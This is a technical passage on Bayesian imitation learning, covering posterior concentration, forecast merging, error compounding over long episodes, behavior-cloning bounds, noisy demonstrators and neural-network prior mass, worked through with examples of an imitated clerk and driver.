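The averages are over the demonstrator's actions, so the first average is the KL divergence. D(r_T, S_T) is the largest number of policies in S_T that are all at least r_T apart. The sets S_T form a sieve and usually grow with T. Under these conditions, for a large enough constant M, the posterior mass of policies at distance M r_T or more from the demonstrator goes to zero in probability.

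The prior-mass condition makes the denominator at least exp(−(c + 2) T r_T²), except with probability at most 1/(T r_T²). The condition includes the squared log ratio in order to guarantee this. The regret bound averages over histories, so it uses only the mean of the log ratio, but a posterior depends on one particular history, where the log ratio may be far from its mean. Limiting the squared log ratio also limits its variance, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives the probability bound.

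The second condition limits the number of balls so that tests can detect distant policies inside the sieve. Policies outside the sieve need no tests because their prior mass is small. Their average contribution to the numerator is at most that mass, which is smaller than the denominator by a factor of exp(−2 T r_T²).

Only the first condition matters for prediction. It requires the prior to put mass of at least exp(−c T r_T²) on the KL neighborhood of radius r_T², so the neighborhood bound gives a regret of at most (1 + c) T r_T². The second and third conditions are extra assumptions used to show that the posterior concentrates.

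When prior mass falls like exp(−Cε^(−a)), the smallest r_T² satisfying the first condition is of order T^(−1/(1+a)), the same as the best radius in the regret bound. For policies with a fixed number of parameters, the theorem gives a distance that is too large by a logarithmic factor. Ghosal and colleagues give a refined version that compares the prior mass at each distance with the mass close to the demonstrator, and it gives the correct order of 1/√T. After 10,000 actions from the demonstrator with rate 0.3, about 97 percent of the posterior lies within 0.01 of the observed share of A's.

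*Entropies and Rates of Convergence for Maximum Likelihood and Bayes Estimation* (Ghosal and van der Vaart, 2001) allows separate rates for prior mass and the number of balls, and the slower one determines the result. The paper applies this to mixtures of bell curves, which could describe a driver's steering angles. If the true density is such a mixture, with widths in a known range and thin enough tails, the posterior concentrates around it at a rate of (ln T)^κ/√T for some κ of at least 1, almost as fast as with finitely many parameters.

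Sometimes no prior can satisfy the condition on squared log ratios. Kleijn and Zhao give an example in which the data are whole numbers k with probabilities proportional to 1/(k (ln k)³). Candidates with a higher power of k have finite divergence from this distribution, but the average squared log ratio is infinite. Kleijn and Zhao show that mass in ordinary KL neighborhoods is enough under a mild integrability condition. With finitely many actions, mixing a little uniform choice into every candidate also avoids the problem, because it bounds the log ratio.

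Even when the posterior concentrates near the demonstrator, the policy with the highest weight may be far away. Suppose 99 percent of the posterior is spread evenly over 10,000 near-copies of the demonstrator and 1 percent is on a single distant policy. The distant policy then has about 100 times the weight of any near-copy. A safer choice is the policy whose surrounding ball of a given radius contains the most posterior mass. Ghosal and colleagues show that if this ball and the ball of the same radius around the demonstrator each contain more than half of the posterior, they must overlap, so the chosen policy is within twice that radius of the demonstrator.

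### A posterior that never settles

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, gives early examples of inconsistent posteriors when estimating the location of a distribution of unknown shape. Barron and colleagues explain that the prior there had mass in every weak neighborhood of the truth but none at finite KL divergence, so Schwartz's first condition failed. They then construct an example in which the posterior fails even though every KL neighborhood of the truth has positive prior mass.

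Suppose the demonstrator repeatedly picks a number between 0 and 1, such as how far to press a pedal, uniformly and independently each time. Half of the prior is on smooth policies, each indexed by its divergence θ from the demonstrator, where θ is between 0 and 1 and has density proportional to e^(−1/θ). The policies within divergence ε of the demonstrator therefore have positive prior mass for every ε > 0, but that mass shrinks roughly like e^(−1/ε) as ε approaches 0.

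The other half of the prior's weight is on jagged policies. For each whole number N, the pedal's range is divided into 2N² equal strips. A jagged policy has twice the demonstrator's density on exactly half of the strips and zero density on the rest. The total weight for each N is proportional to 1/N² and is split equally among the possible choices of strips. Every jagged policy is at a Hellinger distance of 0.77 from the demonstrator.

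A given jagged policy has only a 2^(−T) chance of allowing all of the demonstrator's first T actions, but if it does, its likelihood is 2ᵀ times hers. When N is at least T, the fraction of strip choices that contain all the observed actions is 2^(−T), up to a constant factor. This fraction nearly cancels the 2ᵀ gain in likelihood, and the jagged half's contribution shrinks only like 1/T. The smooth half's contribution shrinks roughly like e^(−2√T), because −1/θ − Tθ is never greater than −2√T.

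Barron and colleagues prove that the jagged policies' share of the posterior comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. Their bounds imply that in at least half of all histories, the smooth policies have less than e^(−186) of the posterior after 10,000 actions. An imitator that draws a single policy at that point in such a history will almost certainly never use half of the pedal's range.

The mixture still predicts well. The smooth policies alone give a neighborhood bound of about 208 nats after 10,000 actions, or 0.02 nats per action. The true regret is at most about 12.4 nats, because the average of the jagged policies is nearly uniform, like the average of the deterministic sequences in the fair-coin example.

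The prior in this example gives too much weight to jagged policies with many strips. If the weight on N fell like e^(−N²) instead of 1/N², a sieve could limit N to a small multiple of √T. The number of balls would then be manageable, the prior mass outside the sieve would be exponentially small, and the posterior would concentrate near the demonstrator.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

A learning rate η below 1 makes tests unnecessary. The tests were needed because the average of L(π) can equal 1 even for a distant policy. For independent observations, the average of L(π)^η is

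(Σₐ π*(a)^(1−η) π(a)^η)ᵀ

At η = 1, the sum is 1 if π gives probability only to actions the demonstrator can take. For any η between 0 and 1, it is less than 1 unless the two policies agree. At η = ½, it equals 1 − h²/2, so the average is at most exp(−Th²/2). Policies at distance r or more therefore contribute at most exp(−Tr²/2) in total to the average numerator, even if there are infinitely many of them. Some of these policies can still fit the data well by chance, but the square root reduces the effect of these lucky fits enough to offset their number, so the only remaining condition is prior mass near the demonstrator.

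In the pedal example, a jagged policy has a likelihood ratio of 2ᵀ with probability 2^(−T) and zero otherwise, so the average of its square root is 2^(−T/2). After 10,000 actions, the jagged half's average contribution is below e^(−3,400), while the smooth half's is typically around e^(−146). Nearly all of the modified posterior mass is therefore on smooth policies.

Fixing η at ½ does not change the order of the convergence rate, and Syring and Martin find that decreasing η slowly toward zero also has a negligible effect on it.

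### Demonstrations that depend on one another

The argument for η = ½ extends to demonstrators who learn or change their habits. After any history, the average of √(π/π*) for the next action is 1 minus half the squared Hellinger distance at that step. Let H_T(π) be the sum of these squared distances along the observed history. Multiplying the steps together gives

E [ √L(π) · exp(H_T(π)/2) ] ≤ 1

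The environment's probabilities cancel in L(π), as they did in the regret bound. Policies with H_T(π) of at least Tr² again contribute at most exp(−Tr²/2) to the average numerator. The KL neighborhood gives a lower bound on the denominator, by Markov's inequality instead of the law of large numbers. With high probability, most of the posterior weight then goes to policies whose average squared distance from the demonstrator is at most a constant multiple of the neighborhood bound divided by T. This distance, too, covers only situations that occurred in the demonstrations.

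Ordinary Bayes, with η = 1, needs tests that work on whole histories. Ghosal and van der Vaart (2007), in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations*, prove rate theorems using distances based on such tests. The theorems cover independent observations with different distributions, Markov processes and stationary Gaussian time series. A demonstrator's actions form a Markov process if each depends only on the one before it. If the environment resets and the demonstrator behaves the same way in every episode, each episode is an independent observation, and the original theorems apply to distributions over episodes. For a clerk whose habits drift over several months, someone would have to construct the tests for that set of candidates.

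### Forecasts of the distant future

Game theorists have studied a stronger form of prediction, in which forecasts of the entire future become accurate. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered repeated games in which each player starts with a belief about how the opponents play. A belief has a "grain of truth" if it is a mixture that gives positive weight to the strategies the opponents actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player has such a belief and responds optimally to it, the players learn to predict the future of the game and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by being the only one to change strategy.

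An imitator's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight w(π*) to the demonstrator's exact policy π*. The textbook bound then limits regret over an infinite run to ln(1/w(π*)). No step has negative regret, so the regret remaining after step T must go to zero as T grows. By the chain rule, this remainder is the expected KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the mixture's distributions over everything that happens after T. By Pinsker's inequality, if the remainder is 0.0002 nats, the mixture's largest error in the probability of any future event is at most 0.01 on average.

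David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a more general result in 1962. It requires only absolute continuity, meaning that every event with positive probability under the demonstrator also has positive probability under the mixture, including events that depend on the whole infinite history. The mixture then merges with the demonstrator, meaning that, with probability one, the largest error in its probabilities for future events goes to zero.

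Merging doesn't mean that the posterior settles on the demonstrator. If a candidate differs slightly from her in the first 100 actions and agrees with her from then on, the ratio of its posterior weight to hers stays fixed after step 100. This doesn't make forecasts worse, because from then on the two give the same predictions.

Prior mass near the demonstrator does not by itself guarantee merging. Suppose the demonstrator picks A at a rate of 0.3 and the imitator has a uniform prior over rates. The event that the long-run share of A's is exactly 0.3 has probability one under the demonstrator but zero under the mixture, however much data the imitator has seen. Forecasts of the near future are still accurate. After 10,000 actions, the expected divergence is 0.005 nats over the next 100 actions, but 2.3 nats over the next million.

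In 1996, Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky proved that prior mass around the truth gives a weaker property, almost weak merging. With probability one, forecasts any fixed number of steps ahead become accurate at all but a vanishing share of times. With finitely many actions, this holds if, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive mass to the policies that, after every history, assign each next action at least 1 − ε times the demonstrator's probability. The mixture's probability for a history of T steps is then at least that mass times (1 − ε)ᵀ times the demonstrator's, so its average loss per step cannot stay much above the demonstrator's.

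Mass in KL neighborhoods gives a similar result on average, because if regret grows more slowly than T, the share of steps with a large divergence goes to zero, though such steps may keep occurring forever. Suppose a demonstrator always picks A except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where she follows a fixed sequence of A's and B's, and the imitator initially assigns every such sequence equal probability. The first million steps include only 19 of these choices, and the total regret is 13.2 nats. But at every power of two, however late, the imitator gives the right action a probability of only one half.

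## What does a small per-step divergence guarantee over a long run?

The bounds so far limit the imitator's prediction errors while the demonstrator acts. But people build imitators to act alone, and then each action the imitator takes becomes part of the history it acts on next. An imitator of a clerk might write 100 replies in one conversation, and an imitator of a driver might steer for 10,000 steps. The imitator's behavior over such a run depends on both the number of demonstrated actions, T, and the number of actions it takes alone, H.

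### From single actions to whole episodes

Suppose the imitator learns from n episodes of H actions each, so T = nH, and the environment resets between episodes. Over all T actions, the neighborhood bound is −ln W(B_ε) + nHε. Dividing by n gives

average divergence per episode ≤ −ln W(B_ε)/n + Hε

More episodes shrink the first term of the bound but not the second. The hypothetical million-bit program comes within 0.005 nats per action of a human demonstrator. Its first term is about 693,000/n nats, which falls to 1 nat after about 693,000 episodes. If an episode has 1,000 actions, its second term is 5 nats however many episodes the imitator sees. Only prior mass closer to the demonstrator can lower the second term, and with an approximation gap of ε₀ the bound never drops below Hε₀.

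By the chain rule, the H one-step divergences add up to the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution over whole episodes to the imitator's. The bound therefore applies to episodes that the imitator produces alone, provided it keeps updating its posterior as if the demonstrator had chosen its actions. Over one episode, this imitator produces the same distribution of histories as one that samples a single policy from the posterior at the start and follows it to the end, because both give each history the posterior-weighted average of its probabilities under the candidate policies.

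When a smooth family of policies contains the demonstrator, the per-episode bound depends only weakly on the episode length H. The best radius is ε = d/(2T), where T = nH, so Hε = d/(2n), and the rest of the bound depends on H only through ln T. For the rate-0.3 demonstrator, 100 episodes of 100 actions give a total bound of 5.2 nats, or 0.052 nats per episode.

### What the divergence implies about events

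From here on, let ε be the imitator's own per-step divergence from the demonstrator, so its divergence over an episode is Hε. Pinsker's inequality turns this number into a statement about behavior. For any event that the record of an episode can show, such as a crash or a refund of more than $100,

|imitator's probability − demonstrator's probability| ≤ √(Hε/2)

Over 1,000 actions, guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 requires ε ≤ 0.00002. At ε = 0.01, the bound is 2.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is tighter for large divergences, but it still allows a difference of up to 0.99998 at this ε.

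The same limit holds for rewards. Suppose an episode's total reward is between 0 and 1, and the environment's state records everything that has happened. Then, as Rohatgi and colleagues note, the most the imitator's expected reward can fall short of the demonstrator's, over all such rewards, equals the largest difference between the two in any event's probability.

A better bound exists for events that the demonstrator never causes. Suppose the clerk never deletes a customer's account, and the imitator does so at some point in an episode with probability p. Sort all possible histories into those with a deletion and those without. Merging histories into groups cannot raise the KL divergence. The clerk gives the group without a deletion probability 1 and the imitator gives it 1 − p, so the divergence between the two groupings is ln[1/(1 − p)]. This can be at most Hε, and therefore

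p ≤ 1 − exp(−Hε)

| Per-step divergence | Divergence over 1,000 actions | Largest difference for any event | Largest probability of an event she never causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.010 |
| 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 10 | No limit | 0.99995 |

When Hε is small, the bound for events the clerk never causes is about Hε instead of its square root. For events she rarely causes, the bound falls between the two. If she deletes an account in one episode out of 1,000 and Hε is 0.02, comparing episodes with and without a deletion shows that the imitator deletes one in at most 2.4 percent of episodes. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 10.1 percent.

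The number of demonstrated episodes needed to bring Hε down to 0.02 depends on the prior. In a smooth family with d parameters that contains the demonstrator, the expected divergence in the next episode after n demonstrated episodes is about d/(2n), so about 25 episodes per parameter are enough. For a demonstrator whose exact policy takes 12.5 million bits to specify, the exact-weight bound guarantees 0.02 only after about 433 million episodes.

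### An imitator with a fatal action

The bound of 1 − exp(−Hε) is the best possible because a simple imitator attains it. This imitator multiplies each of the clerk's action probabilities by e^(−ε) and assigns the remaining probability, about ε, to permanently deleting every customer account. For each action the clerk might take, the log ratio between her probability and the imitator's is exactly ε, so the per-step divergence is also ε. The imitator avoids a deletion for H actions with probability exp(−Hε), so it deletes the accounts within H actions with probability 1 − exp(−Hε).

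At ε = 0.01, half of the imitator's runs end in a deletion within 70 actions, and 99.995 percent do within 1,000. Yet the imitator predicts the clerk's actions almost as well as her own policy does. If her choices are as random as those of the rate-0.3 demonstrator, the average log loss is 0.62 nats per action for the imitator and 0.61 for her own policy.

Demonstrations lower the posterior probability of such a candidate, but slowly. Every 100 actions without a deletion reduce its probability relative to a faultless copy by a factor of e. If the fatal action has a probability of 0.00001, the same reduction takes 100,000 actions. If the candidates include no faultless copy and all of them take the fatal action at this rate or more, no amount of data can bring the mixture's rate below it. Averaging over candidates doesn't remove the risk either, since the mixture's probability of a deletion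 during an episode is the posterior-weighted average of the candidates' probabilities.

### Histories the demonstrator never produces

An action the demonstrator never takes adds nothing directly to the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator. If the imitator gives that action some probability, the divergence rises only because less probability is left for the demonstrator's usual actions, and the increase is the same whether the new action is a harmless greeting or a mass deletion. The divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator would be infinite in both cases.

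The guarantee has a second gap because the divergence is averaged over the demonstrator's histories. Once the imitator takes an action she never takes, it is in a history she never produces, so no later step counts toward the sum. Suppose a driver never touches the shoulder of the road, and two imitators each drift onto it with probability 0.00002 per step. One steers back at once and the other accelerates into a ditch, but both have the same divergence from the driver.

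If the imitator never recovers from a slip, its average loss grows with the square of the run's length. Suppose it earns one point per step until it slips, and nothing afterward. With a slip rate of ε per step, it loses about H²ε/2 points on average over H steps, as long as Hε is small. At ε = 0.00002, it loses about 10 of 1,000 points over 1,000 steps, but about 940 of 10,000 over 10,000 steps. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that this quadratic growth can occur in an environment with only three states. Their result led many researchers to favor methods that query the demonstrator during training. In DAgger, the best known of these, the imitator acts, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken.

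### When the demonstrator is one of the candidates

If the demonstrator has positive prior weight, the radius can be zero. The average divergence per episode is then at most ln(1/w(π*))/n, which does not contain H. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves a similar result for behavior cloning with log loss. If the demonstrator belongs to a finite class Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ

h² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n

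Here h is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole episodes, and no event's probability differs between them by more than h. With 531,441 candidates, as in the travel agency example, and a δ of 0.01, h is at most 0.06 after 10,000 episodes. This bound holds whether an episode has 10 actions or 10,000.

For a deterministic demonstrator, the paper shows that the imitator's shortfall in expected reward is at most 4Rh², where the total reward per episode lies between 0 and R. Earlier analyses counted the fraction of wrong actions and assumed each could spoil the rest of the episode, which put an extra factor of H in the bound. The new proof considers the first step at which the imitator departs from what the demonstrator would have done. The two share a history until then, so the chance of a departure during an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. A bound on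 that chance under the demonstrator's histories therefore also holds under the imitator's. Only episodes with a departure can lose reward, and they lose at most R each.

The KL bound gives the same conclusion. A deterministic demonstrator never departs from her own policy, so the imitator departs from it with probability at most 1 − exp(−Hε), and the shortfall is at most R times that probability.

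A demonstrator who acts randomly is harder to match, because even a perfect copy would often choose differently from her. The leading term of the shortfall is of order √(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n), where σ² measures how much her random choices change the reward she can expect. Since σ² is at most R², this bound doesn't contain H either. But reducing the shortfall tenfold now takes 100 times as many episodes instead of ten times, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid this in general.

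The bound can still depend on H through the size of the policy class. Suppose a clerk handles 50 kinds of email and has ten possible actions. If she follows one fixed rule throughout, there are 10⁵⁰ deterministic policies, and ln |Π| is about 115. If she may use a different rule at each of 1,000 steps, ln |Π| is about 115,000, and the required number of episodes grows in proportion. The maximum total reward, R, may also grow with the length of the run. If every step can earn a point, R equals H, and the shortfall for a deterministic demonstrator grows linearly in H instead of quadratically.

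The paper also proves that querying the demonstrator cannot improve on this linear growth in the worst case. Some problems with just two candidate policies leave a shortfall of order H/n, even if she labels every situation the imitator reaches and a single wrong action loses at most one point once she takes over again. Queries can still help with particular policy classes, such as those with a separate rule for each step.

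The experiments test whether neural networks behave as the theorem predicts. In each one, an expert network produces demonstrations, and an imitator with the same architecture learns from them, starting from random weights. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies. The researchers varied the episode length H from 50 to 500 and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average score did not grow with H. For a given number of episodes, the imitator's shortfall was about the same at every length in Walker2d. In Beamrider it was slightly smaller for longer episodes, possibly because they contain more demonstrated actions.

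The results were less favorable in two other tasks. When a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the correct order, its shortfall increased with the number of symbols it had to write. In a simple driving game, the shortfall increased slightly with H. The researchers attribute both increases to the experts, whose task becomes more complex as H grows. As evidence, they show that the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices rises steeply with H for the brackets and only a little for the driving game. This product is a rough proxy for complexity, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

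If the imitator and expert networks have the same architecture, some setting of the imitator's weights matches the expert exactly. Such a setting may not exist when the demonstrator is human.

### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* notes that the shortfall can be of order RHε if even the best candidate takes a wrong action at a fraction ε of steps. A bound without an explicit factor of H is still possible if the misfit is measured over whole episodes, using a divergence stricter than KL. But if the misfit recurs at every step, the episode-level misfit grows with H, and so does the bound.

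Rohatgi and colleagues also point out that log loss may select the wrong candidate. Their two-candidate example can be retold with a clerk whose conversations last 100 replies. One conversation in 1,000 is with a lawyer, and the clerk forwards every message in it. Another 23 percent are with new customers, whom she always greets first. Policy A forwards each message from a lawyer with probability 0.1 but handles everything else perfectly. Policy B handles the lawyers perfectly but fails to greet one new customer in five.

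| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that go wrong | 0.1 percent | 4.6 percent |
| Divergence per conversation, in nats | 0.230 | 0.051 |

Policy B has a lower log loss than policy A, although it makes mistakes in 46 times as many conversations. A loses ln 10 nats on each of a lawyer's 100 messages, or 230 nats in one conversation, while B can miss the greeting only once per conversation. With enough data, a Bayes mixture of the two policies acts like B, because a single conversation with a lawyer multiplies the odds in favor of B by 10¹⁰⁰, which outweighs the evidence against B from about 4,500 ordinary conversations. For policy A, the bound on events the clerk never causes is also very loose, because it allows mistakes in 21 percent of conversations when the true figure is 0.1 percent.

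Hellinger distance ranks the two policies correctly. One episode that goes completely wrong adds at most 2 to the average that makes up h², however many wrong actions it contains. KL divergence sums the log ratios of all the steps and has no upper limit. Birgé's inequality relates the two measures by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio between the demonstrator's probability and the candidate's. When that ratio can reach W for a single action, it can reach W^H for an episode, so its logarithm can be as large as H ln W, which is 230 in the clerk's case.

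A neighborhood defined by KL divergence can therefore exclude candidates that behave almost exactly like the demonstrator. For behavior cloning with log loss, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the selected policy's h² can exceed the best candidate's by a factor of order H ln W, even with unlimited data. They also prove an upper bound of the same order for any fixed probability of failure.

Hellinger distance also stays finite when the selected policy gives zero probability to one of the demonstrator's rare actions. This matters less for a Bayes mixture, which gives an action zero probability only if every candidate with positive posterior weight does.

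### Can a better objective remove the factor of H?

Changing the loss function may not prevent error amplification if the objective is still a sum over steps. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a policy class with a separate rule for each step, in which every such objective can select a policy whose h² is larger than the best candidate's by a factor of order H. This holds even if the learner knows the demonstrator's action probabilities exactly. However, the best candidate in their construction has an h² of only 2^(−H), or about one in a million for 20 steps. Log loss also amplifies larger misfits in the two-policy example, but whether every step-by-step objective must do so remains open.

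The ρ-estimator, which replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, avoids the factor by comparing policies on whole episodes. For each pair of policies, it computes the likelihood ratio of each demonstrated episode and converts it to a score between −1 and 1. It then selects the policy with the highest total score against its strongest rival. In 1,000 of the clerk's conversations, the one with a lawyer adds about 1 point in favor of B. The 230 with new customers add about 0.056 points each in favor of A, for a total of 12.8, so the estimator selects A. In general, the selected policy's h² is at most a constant times the best candidate's, plus a term of order ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Neither the constant nor the added term depends on H.

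However, the score is hard to optimize because it involves a search over pairs of policies and products of H ratios. Rohatgi and colleagues show that part of this difficulty is probably unavoidable. They consider softmax policies whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, for which ordinary log loss is easy to minimize. If a standard cryptographic assumption about noisy parity problems holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant for all such policies. A factor that grows like a small power of H remains possible.

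When the demonstrator has two possible actions, the learner can also compromise by dividing each episode into blocks of K steps and fitting each block as a unit, which reduces the factor from order H to order H/K. The running time rises steeply with K, so only short blocks are practical.

These worst-case results show that log-loss training can fail to find a candidate that behaves well over whole episodes, but they don't establish that a real imitator of people loses a factor of H.

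### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Every guarantee so far compares the imitator with the demonstrator as she is, including her mistakes. If the demonstrator is a clerk who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an irreversible mistake with each action, a perfect imitator has zero divergence from her and still makes at least one such mistake in about 63 percent of runs of 1,000 actions.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, from June 2026, studies what it takes to imitate the clerk without her mistakes. In its model, the demonstrator follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise takes an action from a noise distribution. Matching the noisy demonstrator is no harder than before, and the error still doesn't depend on H. But even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution exactly, matching the clean policy from recorded episodes can take about (1 − η)^(−(H+2))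 times as much data. If 5 percent of actions are mistakes, this factor is 187 for 100 steps and about 2 × 10²² for 1,000.

A mistake can lead to situations that a clean run never reaches. At a 5 percent error rate per step, only about one recorded episode in 169 gets through 100 steps without a mistake. If every mistake takes the demonstrator off the clean path for good, only these episodes show what the clean policy does at the end of a run. The paper proves that in some environments, any method that learns only from recordings needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

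This changes if the demonstrator labels the situations that the imitator itself reaches, because a mistake in one label then doesn't affect the situation at the next step. When the clean policy is deterministic, a small squared Hellinger distance between the noisy labels and the imitator's predictions of them guarantees that the imitator is close to the clean policy. The conversion factor is, up to a constant, (1 + η)/(1 − η)², which is 1.16 at a 5 percent error rate, however long the run. In this case the imitator can learn even if η and the noise distribution are unknown, as long as no single mistake can be as common as the right action. The number of rounds it needs then grows with ln |Π| but not with H. For random clean policies, the number of rounds the paper's main algorithm needs grows with H².

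This qualifies the earlier finding that queries cannot improve on behavior cloning in the worst case, which applies when the imitator aims to match the demonstrator it observes. If the aim is to outperform a demonstrator who makes mistakes, queries can reduce an exponential dependence to a polynomial one or remove the dependence on H altogether.

The experiments compare cloning with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model scores each token. One task is to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate steps. The researchers corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with probability 0.2, and corrupted every token after the first error. Cloning and standard distillation learned nothing from this teacher, even after more than a million interactions. The paper's variant, in which the student always writes its most probable token during training, reached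 perfect accuracy. With an uncorrupted teacher, cloning learned fastest.

The other task, the grade-school math problems in GSM-8K, fits the theory less closely because the student is smaller than the teacher and may be unable to match it. The noisy teacher sampled tokens at a very high temperature, which flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. It solved none of the problems. Of the five methods tested, only one version of the new variant learned to solve any.

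The method requires asking the demonstrator what they would do at every step of the imitator's own runs. A teacher model can answer millions of such queries, but a human clerk cannot.

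## How much prior mass do neural networks put near a target policy, in theory?

For the rate-0.3 demonstrator under a uniform prior, the prior mass of a neighborhood was the width of an interval. But most modern imitators are neural networks, and the natural prior for a network is over its weights, not its policies. Several theorems give lower bounds on the mass that such a prior puts near a target policy, but all of them make assumptions about the target that a human demonstrator may not satisfy.

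### From random weights to random policies

A neural network computes its logits from a long list of numbers, its weights. Let θ be the list and π_θ the resulting policy. If we draw θ at random, for example from an independent bell curve for each weight, then π_θ is a random policy, and its distribution is the prior W. The mass of a neighborhood is the probability of drawing weights whose policy lies inside it:

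W(B_ε) = Prob(π_θ ∈ B_ε)

This is a volume in the space of weights, in which regions of higher prior density count for more.

The smallest possible network has a single weight, which is the log-odds of picking A over B. The rate-0.3 demonstrator has log-odds of −0.85. Weights between about −1.16 and −0.55 give policies within radius 0.01 of hers. If the weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this interval has prior mass 0.17, which adds 1.8 nats to the neighborhood bound.

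In larger networks, many weight settings give the same policy. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the policy unchanged. Many networks also use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. In such a network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged, by a lemma in Kong and Kim's *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024). The prior mass near a target policy comes from all the settings that give that policy, as well as settings whose policies differ only slightly from it.

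### How close the logits have to be

Theorems about neural networks usually bound the error in a network's output, so we need to convert an error in the logits into a KL divergence. Suppose that the network's logit for each action a differs from the target's by u(a), which is always between −δ and δ. Writing out the softmax probabilities p of the target and q of the network gives

KL(p ‖ q) = ln E[exp(u)] − E[u]

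where the averages are over actions drawn from the target. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, the right side is at most one eighth of the square of the range of u. The range is at most 2δ, so

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ δ²/2

A radius of 0.01 therefore allows every logit to be off by about 0.14. With two actions, only the log-odds matter. If they are off by at most δ, the range of u is at most δ and the bound is δ²/8, so the same radius allows the log-odds to be off by 0.28. For the one-weight network, this gives a prior mass of at least 0.16, close to the true 0.17.

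The inequality holds for each history, so the per-step divergence is at most half the average of δ² over the demonstrator's histories. For example, a network whose logits are off by 1 in one history out of 1,000 and exact in the rest has a per-step divergence of at most 0.0005 nats. Many of the theorems bound the largest error over all inputs, which is more than the regret bound requires.

### A box of weights around one good network

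The most direct way to bound the mass is to find one network close to the target and then work out how far its weights can move. Kong and Kim consider ordinary fully connected networks with L hidden layers of r neurons each, and d inputs between −a and a. (Here d counts inputs, not parameters.) If no weight in two such networks exceeds B in absolute value, and corresponding weights differ by at most s, the outputs differ by at most

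a (d + 1) (r + 1)^L B^L (L + 1) s

Suppose the demonstrator's log-odds are exactly the output of a network with 10 inputs between −1 and 1, five hidden layers of 100 neurons, and weights between −1 and 1. The factor in front of s is about 7 × 10¹¹, so to keep the log-odds within 0.28 of the demonstrator's, each weight can move by only 4 × 10⁻¹³. Under a standard normal prior, a weight lands in its allowed interval with probability at least 2 × 10⁻¹³, which has a negative logarithm of about 29 nats. Summed over the network's 41,601 weights, this comes to about 1.2 million nats. At a radius of 0.01, the imitator would need about 122 million demonstrated actions before the prior-mass term fell to 0.01 nats per action.

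This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that all the small changes reinforce one another in every layer. If each weight could move by 0.001 instead, the negative log prior mass would be 7.6 nats per weight, or about 318,000 nats in total. Each of the five layers also has 100! equivalent orderings of its neurons, but counting them all lowers the total by only about 1,800 nats.

The demonstrator's log-odds may not exactly match any network's output, so Kong and Kim prove an approximation theorem for targets with smoothness β, where β = 2 means roughly that the function has bounded curvature. For every large enough whole number M, some network with depth proportional to ln M and width proportional to M^d comes within a constant times M^(−2β) of the target everywhere. Its weights stay below a constant that does not depend on M.

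That last property makes bell-curve priors work. Earlier theorems for fully connected networks needed weights as large as M². At a weight of 100, the density of a standard bell curve is e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times lower than at zero, while that of the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution is only about 10,000 times lower. Earlier results for these networks therefore used heavy-tailed priors, or uniform priors over a range that grew with the data. Other work used sparse networks, with priors that set most weights to zero.

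Kong and Kim place a mild condition on the prior. Over any fixed range of weights, its joint density must be at least some positive constant raised to the power of the number of weights, where the constant doesn't depend on that number. Independent Gaussian and Laplace priors satisfy this, as do many priors that also draw the scale of the weights at random. A uniform prior between −1 and 1 does not, because it gives larger weights zero density. The condition also fails for a common way of initializing networks, which draws weights with a variance of about one over the width. At a width of 100, a weight of 1 is ten standard deviations from zero, and the density at 1 relative to the density at zero falls exponentially as the network widens.

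Combining the approximation theorem with the box gives a prior mass W for a neighborhood whose radius shrinks suitably with the number of demonstrations T:

−ln W ≤ constant × T^(d/(2β+d)) × (ln T)³

The power of T comes from the number of weights needed for a good approximation. One factor of ln T comes from the network's depth, and the other two from the tiny distance each weight can move. Since the bound on logit errors holds for any sequence of inputs, the regret bound does not require independent demonstrations.

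| Target with β = 2 | Growth of regret bound | Nats per action after a million actions | Actions needed for 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs | T^0.714 | 0.019 | 10 million |
| 1,000 inputs | T^0.996 | 0.95 | 10⁵⁰² |
| 1,000 inputs, combined three at a time | T^0.429 | 0.0004 | 3,200 |

The table leaves out significant constants and logarithmic factors. After a million actions, (ln T)³ is about 2,600, which raises the figure for 10 inputs to about 51 nats per action. Even if the unknown constant is 1, that bound stays above ln 2, the value for a coin flip between two actions, until about 2 × 10¹⁷ actions.

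For 1,000 inputs, the result is useless even without the logarithms. A better prior would not help, because the power d/(2β + d) matches the one in Haussler and Opper's worst-case lower bound for this class of targets.

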